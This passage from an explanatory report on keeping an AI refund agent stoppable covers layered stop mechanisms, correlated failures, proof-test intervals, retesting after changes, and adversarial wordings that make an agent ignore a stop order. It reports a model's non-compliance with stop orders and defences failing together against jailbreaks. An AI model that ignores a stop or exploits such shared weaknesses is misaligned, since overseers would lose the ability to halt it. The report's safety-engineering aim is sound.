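| Stops in which a shared cause defeats both layers | Stops in which both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.12%, or about 1 in 850 |
| 0.5% | 0.51%, or about 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

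In the last row, the freeze adds nothing, because it fails every time the checkpoint does.

Two layers can also fail together without sharing any equipment, if the same conditions are hard for both. Suppose both fail only during outages, when 10% of stops occur, and that the checkpoint fails in 10% of those stops and the freeze in 20%. Their overall failure rates are still 1% and 2%. Even if they fail independently within an outage, both fail in 2% of those stops, or 0.2% of all stops, which is ten times the 0.02% estimated by multiplying their overall rates.

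*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The defences tended to fail together in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Most of the correlations between different types of defence disappeared after the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, which suggests that some attacks were hard for all the defences to stop. At a correlation of 0.30, the shop's two layers would fail together in 0.44% of stops, 22 times the simple estimate.

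The shop can reduce shared causes of failure by making the layers different. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests using different signal paths, technologies and power sources. For example, a manager could telephone the provider to ask for a freeze, using an account that doesn't depend on the shop's login system. Using the same language model for two checks would be a poor choice, because a message that misleads it in one check may well mislead it in the other.

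Confirming the 0.02% figure directly would take 14,978 clean tests of both layers together. The tester can instead disable the checkpoint on purpose and test whether the freeze still works, which takes 149 clean tests to support a freeze failure rate below 2%. But disabling the checkpoint by hand doesn't reproduce what would break it in real use, so the tester should also inject likely shared causes of failure, such as a network fault or an expired password, and check whether either layer still works.

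### Proof tests for a stop that can break unnoticed

The figures so far describe the stop as it was during testing. If someone later changes a password that the stop depends on, the fault may go unnoticed until a manager next presses the button. Suppose such a fault occurs once every two years. With eight stops a year at random times and no other checks, about 6% of stops would fail for this reason alone.

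A proof test limits how long a hidden failure can last. With a test every month, about one month in 24 contains a failure. The failure can begin at any time in that month, so on average the stop is broken for the second half. That is half a month in 24, or 2.1% of the time. In general, for a failure rate λ and a time *T* between tests, the average unavailability is about:

λ*T* / 2

| Time between proof tests | Average unavailability |
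|---|---|
| One year | 21% |
| Three months | 6% |
| One month | 2.1% |
| One week | 0.5% |
| One day | 0.07% |

(The simple formula gives 25% for yearly tests. It overestimates when the interval is long because it allows for more than one failure between tests, although the stop can only break once before someone repairs it.)

The shop wants fewer than 1% of its stops to fail during an outage, and that limit has to cover both hidden failures between proof tests and failures of a working stop. Monthly proof tests are therefore too infrequent, however well the stop performed at first. With weekly tests, hidden failures account for about 0.5%, which leaves 0.5% for failures of a working stop. Showing that those failures stay below 0.5% takes 598 clean tests, instead of the 299 needed for 1%.

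The formula also assumes that the proof test finds every hidden failure and that repairs are immediate. Suppose the weekly test never checks the nightly retry job, which accounts for one hidden failure in ten, and the shop tests everything only once a year. The failures that the weekly test can find contribute about 0.4% unavailability, and the unchecked ones add about 2.5 percentage points. The total of 2.9% is higher than it would be with a complete test every month. If the agent keeps running during a two-day repair, that adds about 0.3 percentage points.

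A proof test has to use the live stop path, because a test copy has its own passwords and connections. Pausing refunds for five minutes would delay about 150 customers, so the shop could run the test in a quiet hour, as long as the agent still has enough work to show that the stop had an effect. A real stop can replace the next proof test if staff check every observed channel afterwards.

### Changes that void earlier results

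Hidden failures in software usually begin when somebody changes something and rarely come from wear, so a test right after a change is more useful than one on a fixed date. The table lists what the shop would have to retest.

| Change | Earlier results that no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, model version or model setting | Whether the model obeys a stop and keeps its limits under stress | Both, in every stress condition |
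| New instructions or a new wording of the stop order | The same results | Both, starting with the condition that had the narrowest margin |
| A new tool | The claim that every side effect has an observed channel | A control run and stop tests in which the agent uses the tool |
| A new permission or password | The claim that a stop removes all access | An attempt to use each credential after a stop |
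| A change to the harness, scheduler or sub-agents | The claim that everything halts within the deadline | Stop tests in every stress condition |
| More claims than the tested peak | Results under heavy load | Load tests at double the new peak |

A small change to an agent's surroundings can have a large effect on its test results. Claude Fable 5's reported non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 0% with signatures and 23.0% without them, although part of that gap comes from stricter counting in the unsigned runs. A shop that removed the signature check to simplify its software could not rely on the 0% figure.

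Good results for an old version can reduce the testing a new one needs, but can't eliminate it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version of a self-driving vehicle still needs some road tests, because reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next.

Retesting can take longer than the time between updates. With ten test copies and 24 hours per test, the shop's 477 tests would take 48 days. If its supplier released a new model every month, the shop would never finish testing one before the next came out. It could skip some releases or move the test copies' clocks forward. It could also rely more on controls that don't involve the model. For example, if the tester checked the checkpoint with a script that always requests refunds, those results would still apply after the model changed.

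The shop should also ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed, since an unannounced update won't trigger a retest. As a backup, it could send 59 stop orders to a test copy every night. If the failure rate jumped to 5%, each batch would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, provided the orders came from enough different claims.

### Can a failure rate describe a language model?

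All these calculations assume that failures happen at random. That is reasonable for a valve, but a language model's failures depend on its recent input, which an attacker can choose to make failures more likely.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the refund agent ignore a stop. A tester who tries 299 wordings at random would miss it 97% of the time and could report a failure rate below 1%. An attacker who found that wording could use it every time, raising the failure rate to 100%.

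*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail, so testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses need. It also says that drawing reliable bounds from an agent's interdependent steps is still an unsolved problem. In a comment to NIST based on 14 models, Princeton University researchers noted growing reports that agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks, though they called their own findings preliminary.

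*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) calculates bounds for agents choosing among tools "under a declared distribution", a stated way of generating the test cases. It argues that any larger analysis of failures in use has to build on bounds like these. Bensalem and colleagues also keep probabilities, and propose separate bounds for separate layers of protection, each with stated assumptions.

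A bound of this kind doesn't cover cases outside the stated distribution, but the shop can estimate how much those cases matter. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) splits the total failure probability into a part inside the intended scope of use and a part outside it. If 95% of real stops resemble the tests and fail less than 1% of the time, the total failure probability is below 6% even if every other stop fails. To use this calculation, the shop has to keep checking what share of its live stops fall outside the tested conditions.

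The reply works well for ordinary faults, such as slow providers and lost messages, which don't adapt to the shop's defences, but less well for attacks, because the attacker chooses which cases the agent faces. The shop should report attack tests separately, for example as "five testers spent 40 hours each trying to keep the agent running after a stop, and none succeeded". A buyer can't get a failure rate from that result but can see how hard the testers tried. If an attack makes the model ignore the stop, the checkpoint still has to block its refunds, and the shop can test that without guessing what an attacker might write.
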